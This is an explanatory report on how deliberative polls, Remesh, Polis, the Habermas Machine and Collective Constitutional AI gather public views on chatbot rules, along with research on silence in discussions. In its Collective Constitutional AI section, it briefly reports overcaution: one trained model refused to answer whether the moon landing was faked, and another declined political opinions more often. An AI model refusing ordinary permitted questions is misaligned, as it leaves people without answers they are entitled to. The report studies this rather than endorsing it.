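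### Discussion within one community

Deliberative Polls and citizens' assemblies try to put a cross-section of the public in one room. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study in which Google DeepMind researchers instead held separate discussions for women, Latina/o/x people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. The eight discussions took place online between December 2022 and March 2023, with 44 people in the United States. The researchers wanted to find out what rules people from groups with a history of marginalisation would want a chatbot to follow.

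The participants reacted to example conversations. The researchers asked experts on hate speech what kinds of harmful language each community faces, and had a language model generate conversations on those themes. They picked ambiguous ones, since people would have little to discuss if a reply was obviously fine or vile. In one, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that the engineer no longer counts as underprivileged after five years in the industry.

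Participants first rated the appropriateness of each conversation alone, on a seven-point scale, and gave reasons. They then met by video in groups of four to six for 90 minutes, with a professional moderator who asked them to explain their ratings and respond to what others had said. Because they had already rated the conversations, everyone had something to say from the start. After discussing each conversation, they rated it again anonymously. The first group from each community also suggested themes the researchers had missed, which the researchers added to the examples for the second group.

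Two researchers turned the comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules matched what people had said. For example, several groups disliked the chatbot guessing things about its user, so one rule forbids assuming anyone's identity, preferences or intentions unless they state them. Bergman and colleagues then compared the community's rules with the rules developers had written for three models, Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2. About 21% of the community's rules concerned impartiality, compared with 4% for Sparrow and none for the other two. About 11% concerned avoiding harm, compared with 30% to 73% of the developers' rules.

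Some of this gap probably comes from the examples. The researchers had removed or toned down the most toxic material to protect participants, so the groups had less reason to ask for rules against threats and abuse. The participants also never mentioned the long-term dangers of AI, which appear in Claude's rules, but nothing in a chat about scholarships would have prompted them to. The percentages don't measure how many people supported a rule. A rule stayed on the list even if only one of the two researchers had noted it, and the participants never voted on it.

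### What each format gives up

| Format | People | Time | Recruitment | Preparation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative Poll in person | 200–300, in small groups | A weekend | Random sample | Balanced briefing, experts, trained moderators | Surveys before and after |
| Stanford platform | 100 to several thousand, in rooms of 8–15 | Mostly 1–5 hours | Random sample, or as the organiser chooses | Checked agenda, often experts | Questions for experts, usually surveys |
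| Community conversation | Whoever comes | 1.5–3 hours | Open invitation | Simple materials, one facilitator | Notes and messages |
| Community assembly | 15–50 | 1–2 days | Invitations aimed at diversity | Structured agenda and materials | Individual and shared views |
| Citizens' assembly | 30–100 | 4–6 days | Lottery, balanced by demographics | Experts, professional facilitators | Report with recommendations |
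| STELA discussions | 44, in groups of 4–6 | 2 hours, including a survey | Members of chosen communities | Example conversations, moderator | Ratings, and rules that researchers write |

The cost depends mostly on time and travel. If all 29 remaining Snohomish members received their $500, the payments came to $14,500, not counting letters, childcare and staff. Five foundations covered the costs. STELA paid $150 per person, or $6,600 in total, at a much higher hourly rate. The Women's Institute trial needed little more than a hall, some colour printing and Davies's time. Moving a Deliberative Poll online removes the cost of travel, hotels and catering, but organisers still have to recruit and pay participants.

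A small assembly can't estimate public opinion accurately. Even if its members were chosen perfectly at random, an assembly of 29 people that split evenly on a question would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, compared with about 6 for 250 people. This matters less if the purpose is to produce good proposals, because a proposal can be good whoever thought of it. A Deliberative Poll can measure how opinion divides on the organisers' proposals, but participants who think of a better one can't add it to the survey, which the organisers have already written.

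The short formats allow little depth. Ten minutes at a table of five leaves two minutes per person, enough to state a worry but hardly enough to answer someone else's. An open invitation also attracts people who already belong to the group or care about the subject. The STELA discussions kept each community separate, which may have made it easier to talk about shared experiences, but it also meant that nobody had to defend a rule to people from another community who might have objected.

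People who deliberate online miss the informal time together between sessions. Gelauff and colleagues, who built an online deliberation platform, write that people bond over coffee and shared meals in ways the platform hasn't reproduced. They don't measure this, but they have no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in their own platform. In a Finnish experiment they cite, opinions shifted by similar amounts in person, on ordinary video calls and on the platform, so the loss may affect how people feel about one another more than what they conclude. In Snohomish, members swapped phone numbers before going home, and in Randwick, Davies heard some of the criticism of his session over tea and cake.

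Taking part from home makes it easier to drop out. Carers and people who can't travel may find it easier to join, but others have a poor internet connection, little experience with computers or no quiet room. Organisers can offer training, or money for childcare and faster internet, but this uses up some of what they saved on hotels.

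## How do written dialogues bring together the views of many people?

Only one person can talk at a time in a spoken discussion, while a thousand people can answer a question at once in a written dialogue. But reading a thousand answers at ten seconds each would take nearly three hours, and few participants would stay that long. So a written dialogue needs a way to choose which answers each person sees, and a way to work out what the whole group thinks when each person has judged only a few answers.

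Remesh, Polis and the Habermas Machine do this in quite different ways.

### Answering and judging on Remesh

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes how a moderator runs a Remesh dialogue by sending everyone the same series of messages, polls and open questions. One open question was how an AI assistant should handle requests for information about vaccines when doctors haven't reached a consensus. Each participant first writes an answer. The platform then shows them some of the other answers, and they vote on whether they agree. They also choose which answer they prefer from pairs.

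In a live dialogue, each open question takes a few minutes. Afterwards, participants see what percentage of the group agreed with their answer, along with a small set of representative answers. The platform picks this set so that everyone would prefer at least one answer in it to nearly all the others. The moderator also sees the results and can ask an unplanned follow-up question. People can also take part at different times, which is easier to organise, but then they judge only the answers of people who came before them and don't find out how the group rated theirs.

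Participants don't vote on most of the answers. Each time Konya and colleagues used Remesh to develop a policy, they collected nearly 100,000 votes on around 5,000 answers, or about 20 votes per answer, in dialogues of 250 people or more. The platform estimates the remaining votes using a method that Konya, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*. The method combines a latent factor model with a language model. The latent factor model learns a set of numbers for each person and each answer from the votes, and predicts agreement from how well the two sets match. If you have voted like certain other people, and they agreed with an answer you haven't seen, the model predicts that you would agree with it too. The language model takes account of the wording, so the system can use votes on one answer to predict votes on another that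 means much the same, even in another language.

So the percentages on Remesh are mostly predictions, especially for subgroups. In one dialogue, 84 of the 273 participants were 55 or older. If an answer gets 20 votes, only about six will come from that age group.

A screenshot from this dialogue shows several answers to the vaccine question, each with an estimated 55% agreement. In one, the AI would rely heavily on official sources such as the World Health Organization, and in another it would "steer clear of the topic all together". If both estimates are right, at least 10% of the participants agreed with both answers. This is possible because people judge each answer separately and both can sound sensible. But the model may also have pulled its estimates towards the average because it had so few votes. Either way, 55% agreement with an answer doesn't mean that 55% would choose it over the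 alternatives.

### From a first dialogue to a final policy

Konya and colleagues, one of the teams with a grant from OpenAI, used Remesh to write guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Each policy took about two weeks, and recruiting the participants cost between $9,544 and $12,000.

The process began with a dialogue among 250 to 300 Americans. They learned about the issue, answered questions meant to bring out their experiences and the trade-offs involved, and then suggested what the policy should be.

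Software then picked out the answers with the highest bridging scores. An answer's bridging score was its estimated level of agreement in the group that agreed with it least, among groups defined by characteristics such as age, gender, religion, race and political party. GPT-4 summarised the top answers and turned them into policy clauses. To check that a clause came from the public, the software looked for the answer that best justified it. GPT-4 rated how strongly the answer implied the clause, from 0 to 1, and the software multiplied this rating by the answer's bridging score. For example, a clause about linking to reputable medical sources got a rating of 0.8, and its supporting answer had a bridging score of 0.6, so the clause scored 0.48. This process usually produced 30 to 40 clauses, from which the researchers chose 7 to 15.

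Experts then suggested improvements. The researchers found these experts, who included doctors and United Nations staff, through their own contacts. One draft clause on medical advice required the AI to use "trusted sources" without specifying which ones. The doctors ranked the sources, with medical societies' guidelines at the top and doctors' opinions at the bottom.

In a second dialogue, another 250 to 300 people commented on the revised policy and gave reasons for and against it. The researchers revised the policy again and put the most widely accepted reasons on both sides into a "citizens' statement". Finally, 1,000 new people read the policy and the statement, and said whether they supported each clause and the policy as a whole.

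| Policy | Overall support | Support in the least favourable group |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% |
| Vaccines | 78% | 72% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% |

Republicans were the group least in favour of the vaccine policy, with 72% support compared with 87% among Democrats. The voters had no rival policy to compare it with, and a different set of clauses might have done just as well. The participants were also more excited about AI than Americans in general, and only 7% of them were Hispanic, compared with 19% of the population.

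The doctors' ranking of sources was one of the least popular clauses in the medical policy, with 64% support. A clause telling the AI to make clear that it isn't a doctor got 81%. The ranking may still have made the policy better. Konya and colleagues treat quality and popularity as separate goals and admit that they had no objective way to measure quality.

### How Polis finds opinion groups

Polis has a simpler interface. The organisers post a question and usually add a few seed statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add their own statements, each ideally expressing a single idea.

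Polis has been around since 2012, and Taiwan used it when deciding how to regulate Uber. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, about 2,000 of the 65,000 residents used it to discuss how to improve the area, according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023). The largest conversation, in Germany, had more than 33,000 participants, who cast nearly two million votes on 1,000 statements, according to the *FAQ* of the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis.

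Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* how the software analyses the votes. It makes a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. This is cruder than Remesh's method, because it predicts the same vote for everyone who hasn't seen the statement, regardless of their other votes. The software leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.

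The software then uses principal components analysis to find the two dimensions on which people's votes differ most, and uses them to place everyone on a map. People who vote alike end up close together. Those who have voted on only a few statements would tend to land near the middle, because most of their row consists of averages. To correct for this, the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of the total number of statements divided by the number they voted on. This doubles the distance for someone who has voted on 25 out of 100 statements.

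A clustering method called k-means then divides the map into two to five opinion groups. The software chooses the number that makes the groups most compact and distinct. It switches to a new number only after that number has been the best choice four times in a row, so that the groups on the screen don't change constantly.

Polis doesn't analyse the wording of the statements, and the organisers don't define the groups in advance. On the question of how to depict CEOs, one group might turn out to want pictures that match the workforce, and the other to want an even split. Konya and colleagues instead chose their groups by demographics. Polis can reveal a division that nobody expected, but it allows at most five groups, so a small minority with its own concerns may end up inside a larger group that votes differently on the issues the minority cares about.

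The software also chooses which statements to show people, favouring those that are new, that help to place people on the map, and that get many "agree" votes and few "pass" votes. A statement with no votes has its score multiplied by 9, and this factor falls to 2 after 15 votes. The software then squares the final score, which strengthens all these effects. As a result, every new statement gets an early chance, but people gradually stop seeing one that nobody supports.

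### How to calculate a bridging score

Polis and Remesh use different formulas for the bridging score.

For each opinion group, Polis estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement. It adds 1 to the number of people who agreed and 2 to the number who voted, then divides the first by the second. It multiplies the results for all the groups together:

score = (agree₁ + 1)/(votes₁ + 2) × (agree₂ + 1)/(votes₂ + 2) × …

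The extra 1 and 2 matter when there are few votes. A group that hasn't voted counts as 50%, and a single vote in favour counts as 67% instead of 100%. Passes count as votes, so they lower the score.

Remesh's "max-min" score is just the lowest percentage of agreement in any group.

Suppose ten people want an image generator's pictures of CEOs to match the workforce and ten want an even split. Nine people in the first group and two in the second agree with statement A, that the generator should follow labour statistics. Six people in the first group and five in the second agree with statement B, that the generator should ask users what they want.

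| | First group | Second group | Overall support | Polis score | Remesh score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 55% | 10/12 × 3/12 = 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Statement B | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 55% | 7/12 × 6/12 = 0.29 | 0.50 |

An ordinary vote would be a tie, but both bridging scores favour statement B.

The two formulas can also disagree, as Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) show in *The Structure of Bridging*. In their example, 60 people support a statement, drawn from one group of 70 and another of 30. If 60% of each group supports it, the Remesh score is 0.60 and the Polis score is 0.36 (leaving out the extra 1 and 2). If 30 people from each group support it instead, the Remesh score falls to 0.43, because only 43% of the larger group agrees, but the Polis score rises to 0.43. For a given total number of supporters, the Polis score is highest when half come from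 each group, even if most of the larger group doesn't support the statement. Remesh's score seems closer to what most people would mean by common ground here.

Multiplying also makes a statement's score depend on the number of groups. A statement with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 if there are two groups but only 0.33 if there are five, so Polis scores from different conversations aren't directly comparable. The Computational Democracy Project itself warns in *Group Informed Consensus* that the score can vary a lot depending on how the software draws the groups.

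Blair and colleagues object mainly to both systems' reliance on a single division into groups. A statement about CEOs might have equal support from people who want accuracy and people who want equality, but divide those who worry about privacy from those who don't. They suggest scoring a statement by using each of the other statements to divide people into those who approved of it and those who didn't. The software would compare the two groups' support for the statement being scored, then average the results across all the divisions. In tests on French election data and Polis conversations, such scores were much less sensitive to missing votes than the Polis score.

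When there are many groups, a wrong estimate for just one of them can make Remesh's score too low for a good statement. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem from a 2024 project with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The project added a second score, taken from the Community Notes feature on the social network X. This score comes from a model that treats each vote as the sum of four things: a general tendency to agree, the person's own tendency to agree, the statement's general appeal, and how well the statement's slant matches the person's. The statement's general appeal is its bridging score, because the model accounts separately for support that comes from a shared slant.

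The team kept statements that did well on either measure and had a language model combine them into clearer ones. The peacebuilders then voted on the final wording, so the results didn't depend on estimates. Every final statement had at least 84% support on each side. Peacebuilders are probably more willing than most people to look for common ground, but they reached this level of agreement during a war.

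### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine writes a statement on behalf of a group of about five people. Its developers at Google DeepMind named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The participants discussed British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, rather than the behaviour of AI systems.

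Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person spent five minutes privately writing an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafted 16 possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and software combined the predicted rankings as if they were ballots in an election. The machine did this several times to produce several winners.
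3. The members read these winning statements and ranked them.
4. Each member privately wrote a criticism of the top statement.
5. The machine used the criticisms to write revised statements, and the members ranked those.
6. The members chose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The predicted election in the second step saves people from reading 16 drafts. Its counting method also stops similar drafts from splitting the vote.

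The researchers first compared the machine with human mediators. In each of 75 groups of six, they randomly picked one member to write statements for the others and offered that person a large bonus if the group liked them. The groups preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and their statements were shorter, averaging 105 words against the machine's 126. Participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. According to the paper's summary, the raters also found them fairer, but in the detailed results they saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

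In three further experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked it just because they had put more work into it. To check this, the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms, but gave the machine the criticisms for only some of the revised statements. The groups ranked those statements higher, so the content of the criticisms mattered.

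Participants also rated their own positions before and after the discussions. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two and 60 if it splits four to one. Average agreement rose by about eight points. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average change was equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. In the first experiment, the share of groups where everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

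Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement didn't change. This suggests that reading other people's views isn't enough to bring a group together. However, these people also skipped the criticism stage, which might have changed minds in the other groups. Views also converged without a criticism stage in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which is evidence against that explanation. But the researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it covers only those rounds.

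A system that looks for agreement might ignore minorities. The researchers used a language tool to estimate where each text stood between "agree" and "disagree", and how much each member's opinion had influenced the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Still, more people moved towards the majority than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

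Finally, the researchers recruited a representative sample of 200 people from the UK for three weekly one-hour sessions online. Agreement within groups increased here too. The researchers found some evidence that views shifted in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues call this a virtual citizens' assembly, but participants didn't hear from experts or have a period to learn about the issues. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a group statement may repeat a false belief that everyone in the group shares.

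### A model trained on Polis results

These systems affect an AI model only if a developer uses the results. Anthropic, working with the Collective Intelligence Project, used results from Polis. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how they asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but included only people with some familiarity with generative AI.

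The organisers started with 21 seed statements. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could write their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicate, offensive or irrelevant statements, leaving 275. They also removed some that training couldn't put into practice. For example, they left out "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

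Polis found two opinion groups, but they mostly agreed. On the median statement, the majority vote led the minority vote by 75 percentage points. The researchers wanted the public's constitution to be about as long as Anthropic's, which contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the statements with the highest bridging scores until they had 95 ideas. The lowest score included was 0.723, which requires about 85% agreement in each group, or 100% in one and 72% in the other. They then merged similar statements and turned them into instructions for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

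About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version placed more emphasis on objectivity, giving all sides of an issue, being easy to understand, and being accessible to people with disabilities. Its rules were more likely than Anthropic's to describe what the AI should do rather than what it should avoid. They were also mostly in people's own words, while Anthropic had borrowed from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

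The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, so differences between the models should come from the constitutions.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
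| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows use ratings that work like chess ratings. Anthropic's version led by 22 points on harmlessness, which means winning about 53% of comparisons, so raters found it only slightly more harmless. The difference was barely statistically significant. The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but the text treats it as harmlessness.

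The largest drop in bias was for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model that followed the public's rules explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But on opinion polls about politics, the public's model gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of both liberal and conservative Americans. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion.

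The researchers had no direct test of how well either model followed its constitution. The participants also never decided what the AI should do when two rules conflict, so this was left to the model. For instance, a rule about objectivity could easily clash with one about being friendly.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, which is partly right. The bridging score protects people who form an opinion group of their own. The smaller of the two groups made up about 35% of the people on the map. A statement with unanimous support in the larger group and 72% support in the smaller one would have narrowly failed to qualify, despite having about 90% support overall. But the score doesn't protect a minority whose members are spread across both groups. If 5% of each group objected to a rule because it would harm them, the rule would still score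 about 0.90 and go into the constitution.

### Rating statements and answering reasons

None of these systems lets one participant reply directly to another. If deliberation means giving and weighing reasons, this is a serious limitation, at least for Remesh and Polis.

On Polis, someone who votes against matching CEOs to the workforce may worry about what children will think they can become, or object to using American statistics. The person who wrote the statement sees only a "disagree". The voter can add the objection as a new statement, but Polis may never show it to that person. Most voters don't write anything; there are about ten of them for every person who contributes a statement.

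The Computational Democracy Project argues that limiting people to votes prevents trolling, because nobody can provoke others by replying to them. It adds that voting lets people express a position without putting it into words. These are good reasons to allow only votes among 33,000 strangers, where direct replies could easily turn into thousands of separate arguments. They are weaker reasons in a group of ten, which a moderator could manage.

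Remesh gives people more room to explain their reasons, since they answer open questions in their own words, and a live moderator can ask the group about an objection someone raised. In the policy process, the citizens' statement also carried reasons from one dialogue to the next, but the people who gave those reasons weren't there to defend them. Konya and colleagues list "impersonal interaction" as a limitation, and respond that it's "by design and reduces biases". Participants can't defer to the most confident speaker if they don't know who is speaking. Konya and colleagues also report that some opinions changed during the dialogues, but this could happen without anyone answering an objection.

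The Habermas Machine comes closest to an exchange of reasons. People explain their opinions, criticise an argument in the draft, and can see whether the revision deals with their criticism. But all of this goes through the machine, which acts like a mediator who talks to each side in a separate room. Tessler and colleagues say this avoids some of the social pressure and unequal contributions of a meeting, but admit people miss the chance to get to know one another. Participants also never see each other's original opinions, so they can't check how well the machine has represented anyone else or notice if it leaves out someone else's good objection.

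## Why do participants stay silent?

Silence can mean that nobody has started the discussion or that only a few people are talking, and fixing one problem doesn't necessarily fix the other. A single message from anyone may be enough to start a discussion, but once a few people are talking, the others can still stay quiet for the whole meeting.

### Why nobody goes first

Someone who opens an empty chat has no earlier messages to copy, so they have to guess what kind of message the organisers want. If the question is how an AI should depict a CEO, they could answer with an opinion, a personal story or a technical proposal.

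*One and Done* (McInnis, Murnane and colleagues, 2016) tested whether clearer guidance helps. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to spend ten minutes on a website for discussing the marketplace's terms of use. Nobody told them they had to comment. The empty comment box contained either a plain invitation to comment or an explanation of what to write about, and the wording made no difference to how much people wrote. This is only weak evidence that uncertainty doesn't cause silence, because text that disappears when you start typing is easy to miss. People with more confidence in their own abilities wrote longer and more relevant comments.

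Workers also commented less when they found many comments already there, but more when new ones appeared during their visit. Perhaps people have little to add to a full page, while a new comment shows them that somebody is there to reply. In an empty chat, participants have plenty to say but see no sign that anyone is listening.

Even people who know what they want to say may wait for someone else to begin. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The more people who could act, the less each feels it's up to them. Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005) connect it with people's failure to respond online. In a 2002 experiment by Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam, people were less likely to answer an emailed question if they could see that four others had received it too.

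The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a simple model of this situation in 1985, the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose everyone in a group of n people gains b if the discussion starts, and whoever starts it pays a cost c in effort or embarrassment. Each person would go first if they knew nobody else would, but would prefer someone else to do it. If they all choose independently and are equally likely to volunteer, then in equilibrium the chance that nobody speaks is:

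(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the burden of volunteering is half the benefit, the model predicts that a pair stays silent 25% of the time and a group of ten 46% of the time. Each person in the group of ten has only a 7% chance of volunteering. In a real chat, people can wait and change their minds, so the model may predict long pauses better than permanent silence. It also assumes that everyone is alike, but ten strangers may well include someone who enjoys going first.

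### Losing ideas while others talk

Once a discussion is running, people have to wait their turn, and at least in brainstorming, this reduces the number of ideas they produce. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared groups with the same number of people working alone. In 18 of them, the people working alone produced more distinct ideas in total. The other four, which all used groups of two, found no difference.

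To find out why, Diehl and Stroebe asked 60 psychology students how to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some sat together in groups of four and others worked alone. The rest sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when each of the other three was speaking. The researchers told some of these students to speak only when all the lights were off.

| Condition | Average number of different ideas per four people |
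|---|---|
| Group in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, speaking at any time | 103 |
| Working alone | 106 |

Taking turns roughly halved the number of ideas, whether or not people could hear each other. Each condition had only three sets of four people, but the effect was large enough to be clear.

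Talk filled only 73% of the session, so the groups weren't short of time. Students who had to take turns also weren't significantly more likely to report keeping ideas to themselves, so they may never have had the ideas. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx suggest that waiting to speak interferes with thinking of ideas.

The Stanford platform's queue makes people wait in much the same way, while participants on Remesh can all write at once. But the brainstorming results are counts of ideas, which people can produce without listening to anyone, whereas people who are deliberating need to answer each other and can't do that if they're all talking. The results therefore don't mean that a spoken deliberation loses half its value. Turn-taking also can't explain why Inclusive.AI's pilot chat was slow to start, because nobody there had to wait for a turn.

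### Fear of judgement

Diehl and Stroebe also tested whether people hold back because they fear a bad evaluation. They told some participants that judges would evaluate their ideas. Among people working alone who expected the researchers to assess them individually, this cut the number of ideas per four people from 102 to 66. Among those who expected the researchers to pool their ideas with other people's, it made little difference (82 and 78). So people seem to worry about judgement mainly when they expect to be judged individually, though these numbers are rough because each condition had only two sets of four people.

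Diehl and Stroebe concluded that fear of judgement wasn't a major reason for brainstorming groups' poor results. It may matter more in deliberation, which invites the criticism that brainstorming rules forbid. Hiding people's names might help. Gelauff and colleagues cite a review which concluded that identifying participants may discourage people from taking part in online discussion, but makes the discussion more rational and civil.

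### Unpopular opinions and familiar facts

People may also keep quiet because they think most others disagree with them. The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this the spiral of silence in 1974. In her theory, people fear isolation and watch for signs of which opinions are gaining ground. Those who think they are in the minority say less, which makes their opinion look even rarer and discourages others who hold it. In a discussion about image generators, three confident speeches in favour of an even split of CEOs might convince everyone else that the group agrees, even if half of them would rather the images match the workforce.

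Later research has found the effect, but it's small. Carroll Glynn and colleagues combined 17 studies in 1997 and found a correlation of about 0.05 between thinking that others agree with you and being willing to speak. Jörg Matthes and colleagues found about 0.10 across 66 studies in 2018. Many of these studies ask people what they would do in an imaginary conversation, which may not match what they do in a real one. Matthes and colleagues also found a stronger effect among family, friends and neighbours than among strangers. This kind of silence may therefore be more of a problem in a village hall, where everyone will meet again, than in a video call with people from all over the country.

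Groups also tend to repeat what all their members already know. In a 1985 experiment by the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of four students chose between three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each member knew only some of that candidate's merits. These groups still had all the facts between them, but only 18% chose the best candidate.

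Part of the reason is probability. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all four members of a group know will come up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), and a fact that only one member knows, 30%. So a group loses most when the quiet person is the only one who knows something, such as the only nurse in a discussion about pictures of nurses.

### Measuring unequal participation

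The simplest way to measure silence is to count the people who never speak, but this treats someone who said "I agree" once as a full participant. In *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face*, Showers, Tindall and Davies (2015) measure each person's share of the contributions, share of the words, and average contribution length. They summarise each session with a Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. The index is the average difference between two members' totals, divided by twice the group's average. It is 0 if everyone says the same amount and 1 if one person does all the talking.

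For example, if five people speak for 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1 minutes, the index is 0.43. If they speak for 12, 5, 2, 1 and 0 minutes, it's 0.70.

Showers and colleagues applied these measures to a 2012 experiment in which 961 Americans discussed whether society should ever limit the medical decisions of patients and doctors.

| Format | Gini index for words |
|---|---|
| One two-hour meeting in person | 0.35 |
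| Two meetings in person, a week apart | 0.37 |
| Online Deliberative Poll by voice | 0.44 |
| Citizens' panel in person, 2.5 days | 0.45 |
| Optional online forum, between the two meetings | 0.70 |

People spoke about as equally online as in the citizens' panel, and somewhat less equally than in the shorter meetings. Participation in the forum was far less equal, partly because many people never posted. Even among those who posted, the inequality index was 0.47 in the forum, compared with 0.35 when the same people met in person. Those who posted had also spoken more in the meetings than those who didn't post, so the forum mostly let already talkative people say more.

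Counting participants' words is a better way to measure how equally they spoke than asking for their impressions. In three of the four main formats, Black participants rated the discussion as more equal than white participants did, even though they often spoke a smaller share of the words.

### Who speaks less?

The clearest experiment on gender is by Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*. They formed 94 groups of five people, each with zero to five women. Each group had to agree on a fair way to redistribute money that its members would later earn. The researchers randomly assigned each group to decide by majority or unanimously. If everyone had spoken equally, each person would have had 20% of the talking time.

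| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke for 60% as long as the average man in her group, but women in groups with just one man spoke slightly more than he did. Karpowitz and colleagues argue that a group can ignore a minority under majority rule but needs everyone's consent under unanimity. Unanimity therefore helps a lone woman, but it also helps a lone man, who took almost 29% of the speaking time under that rule.

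The way others treat women seems a more likely explanation for their silence than somebody else having already made their point. If women were quiet because their point had been made, people who agreed with the majority beforehand should have spoken less, but the researchers found that they didn't. *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, by Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, found that women who were outnumbered under majority rule faced more negative interruptions than positive ones, and that both they and others then saw them as less influential.

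All the participants were white, and each combination of decision rule and gender had only six to ten groups. It's also hard to say which rule best matches a dialogue about AI. Participants in a Deliberative Poll don't make a group decision, and the Snohomish assembly's 80% threshold is between a majority and unanimity.

Kim (2025), in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, looked at who spoke in a two-day Deliberative Poll of young Americans, held on the Stanford platform in 2021 in groups of about ten. On the first day, 61 of 589 people (10%) never spoke, and on the second, 39 of 544 (7%). Technical problems may explain some of this silence, because the platform counted speech only if the microphone picked it up. The average person spoke for about three and a half minutes on the first day, but one person spoke for nearly 18.

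Men spoke for 34% longer than women and non-binary participants on the first day and 54% longer on the second. White participants spoke for 22% and 27% longer than others. People with a degree, or studying for a higher one, spoke for 30% and 54% longer than undergraduates. Those with less education than the undergraduates were much more likely to say nothing on the first day, but on the second day, those who spoke did so for 26% longer.

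Kim's statistical model treats seconds of speech almost like independent events, which makes these results look more precise than they are. The differences for men would probably survive a correction, but smaller ones might not. Gender, race and education together explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in speaking time, so organisers can't assume they can predict who will be quiet from demographics.

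Showers and colleagues found no significant gender difference in the online Deliberative Poll, but white participants spoke more and Black participants less. This gap remained after they allowed for age and education. They suggest that the online formats may have had too little facilitation, though the experiment didn't vary facilitation separately.

Format therefore matters, but the studies differ on how. Alice Siu, of the Stanford centre that developed many of these polls, argues that deliberation can be equal if organisers structure it well. Kim's data, however, suggest that structure alone doesn't make speaking time equal.

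### Is AI a harder subject to talk about?

Participants are likely to be quieter about AI than about a familiar topic such as parking, because many don't know how AI systems work or which behaviours a developer could change. Organisers also often ask about fairness, transparency and autonomy, which are hard to discuss without a specific case in mind. Someone with no opinion on fair image generation may have a strong opinion about a generated picture in which every nurse is a woman.

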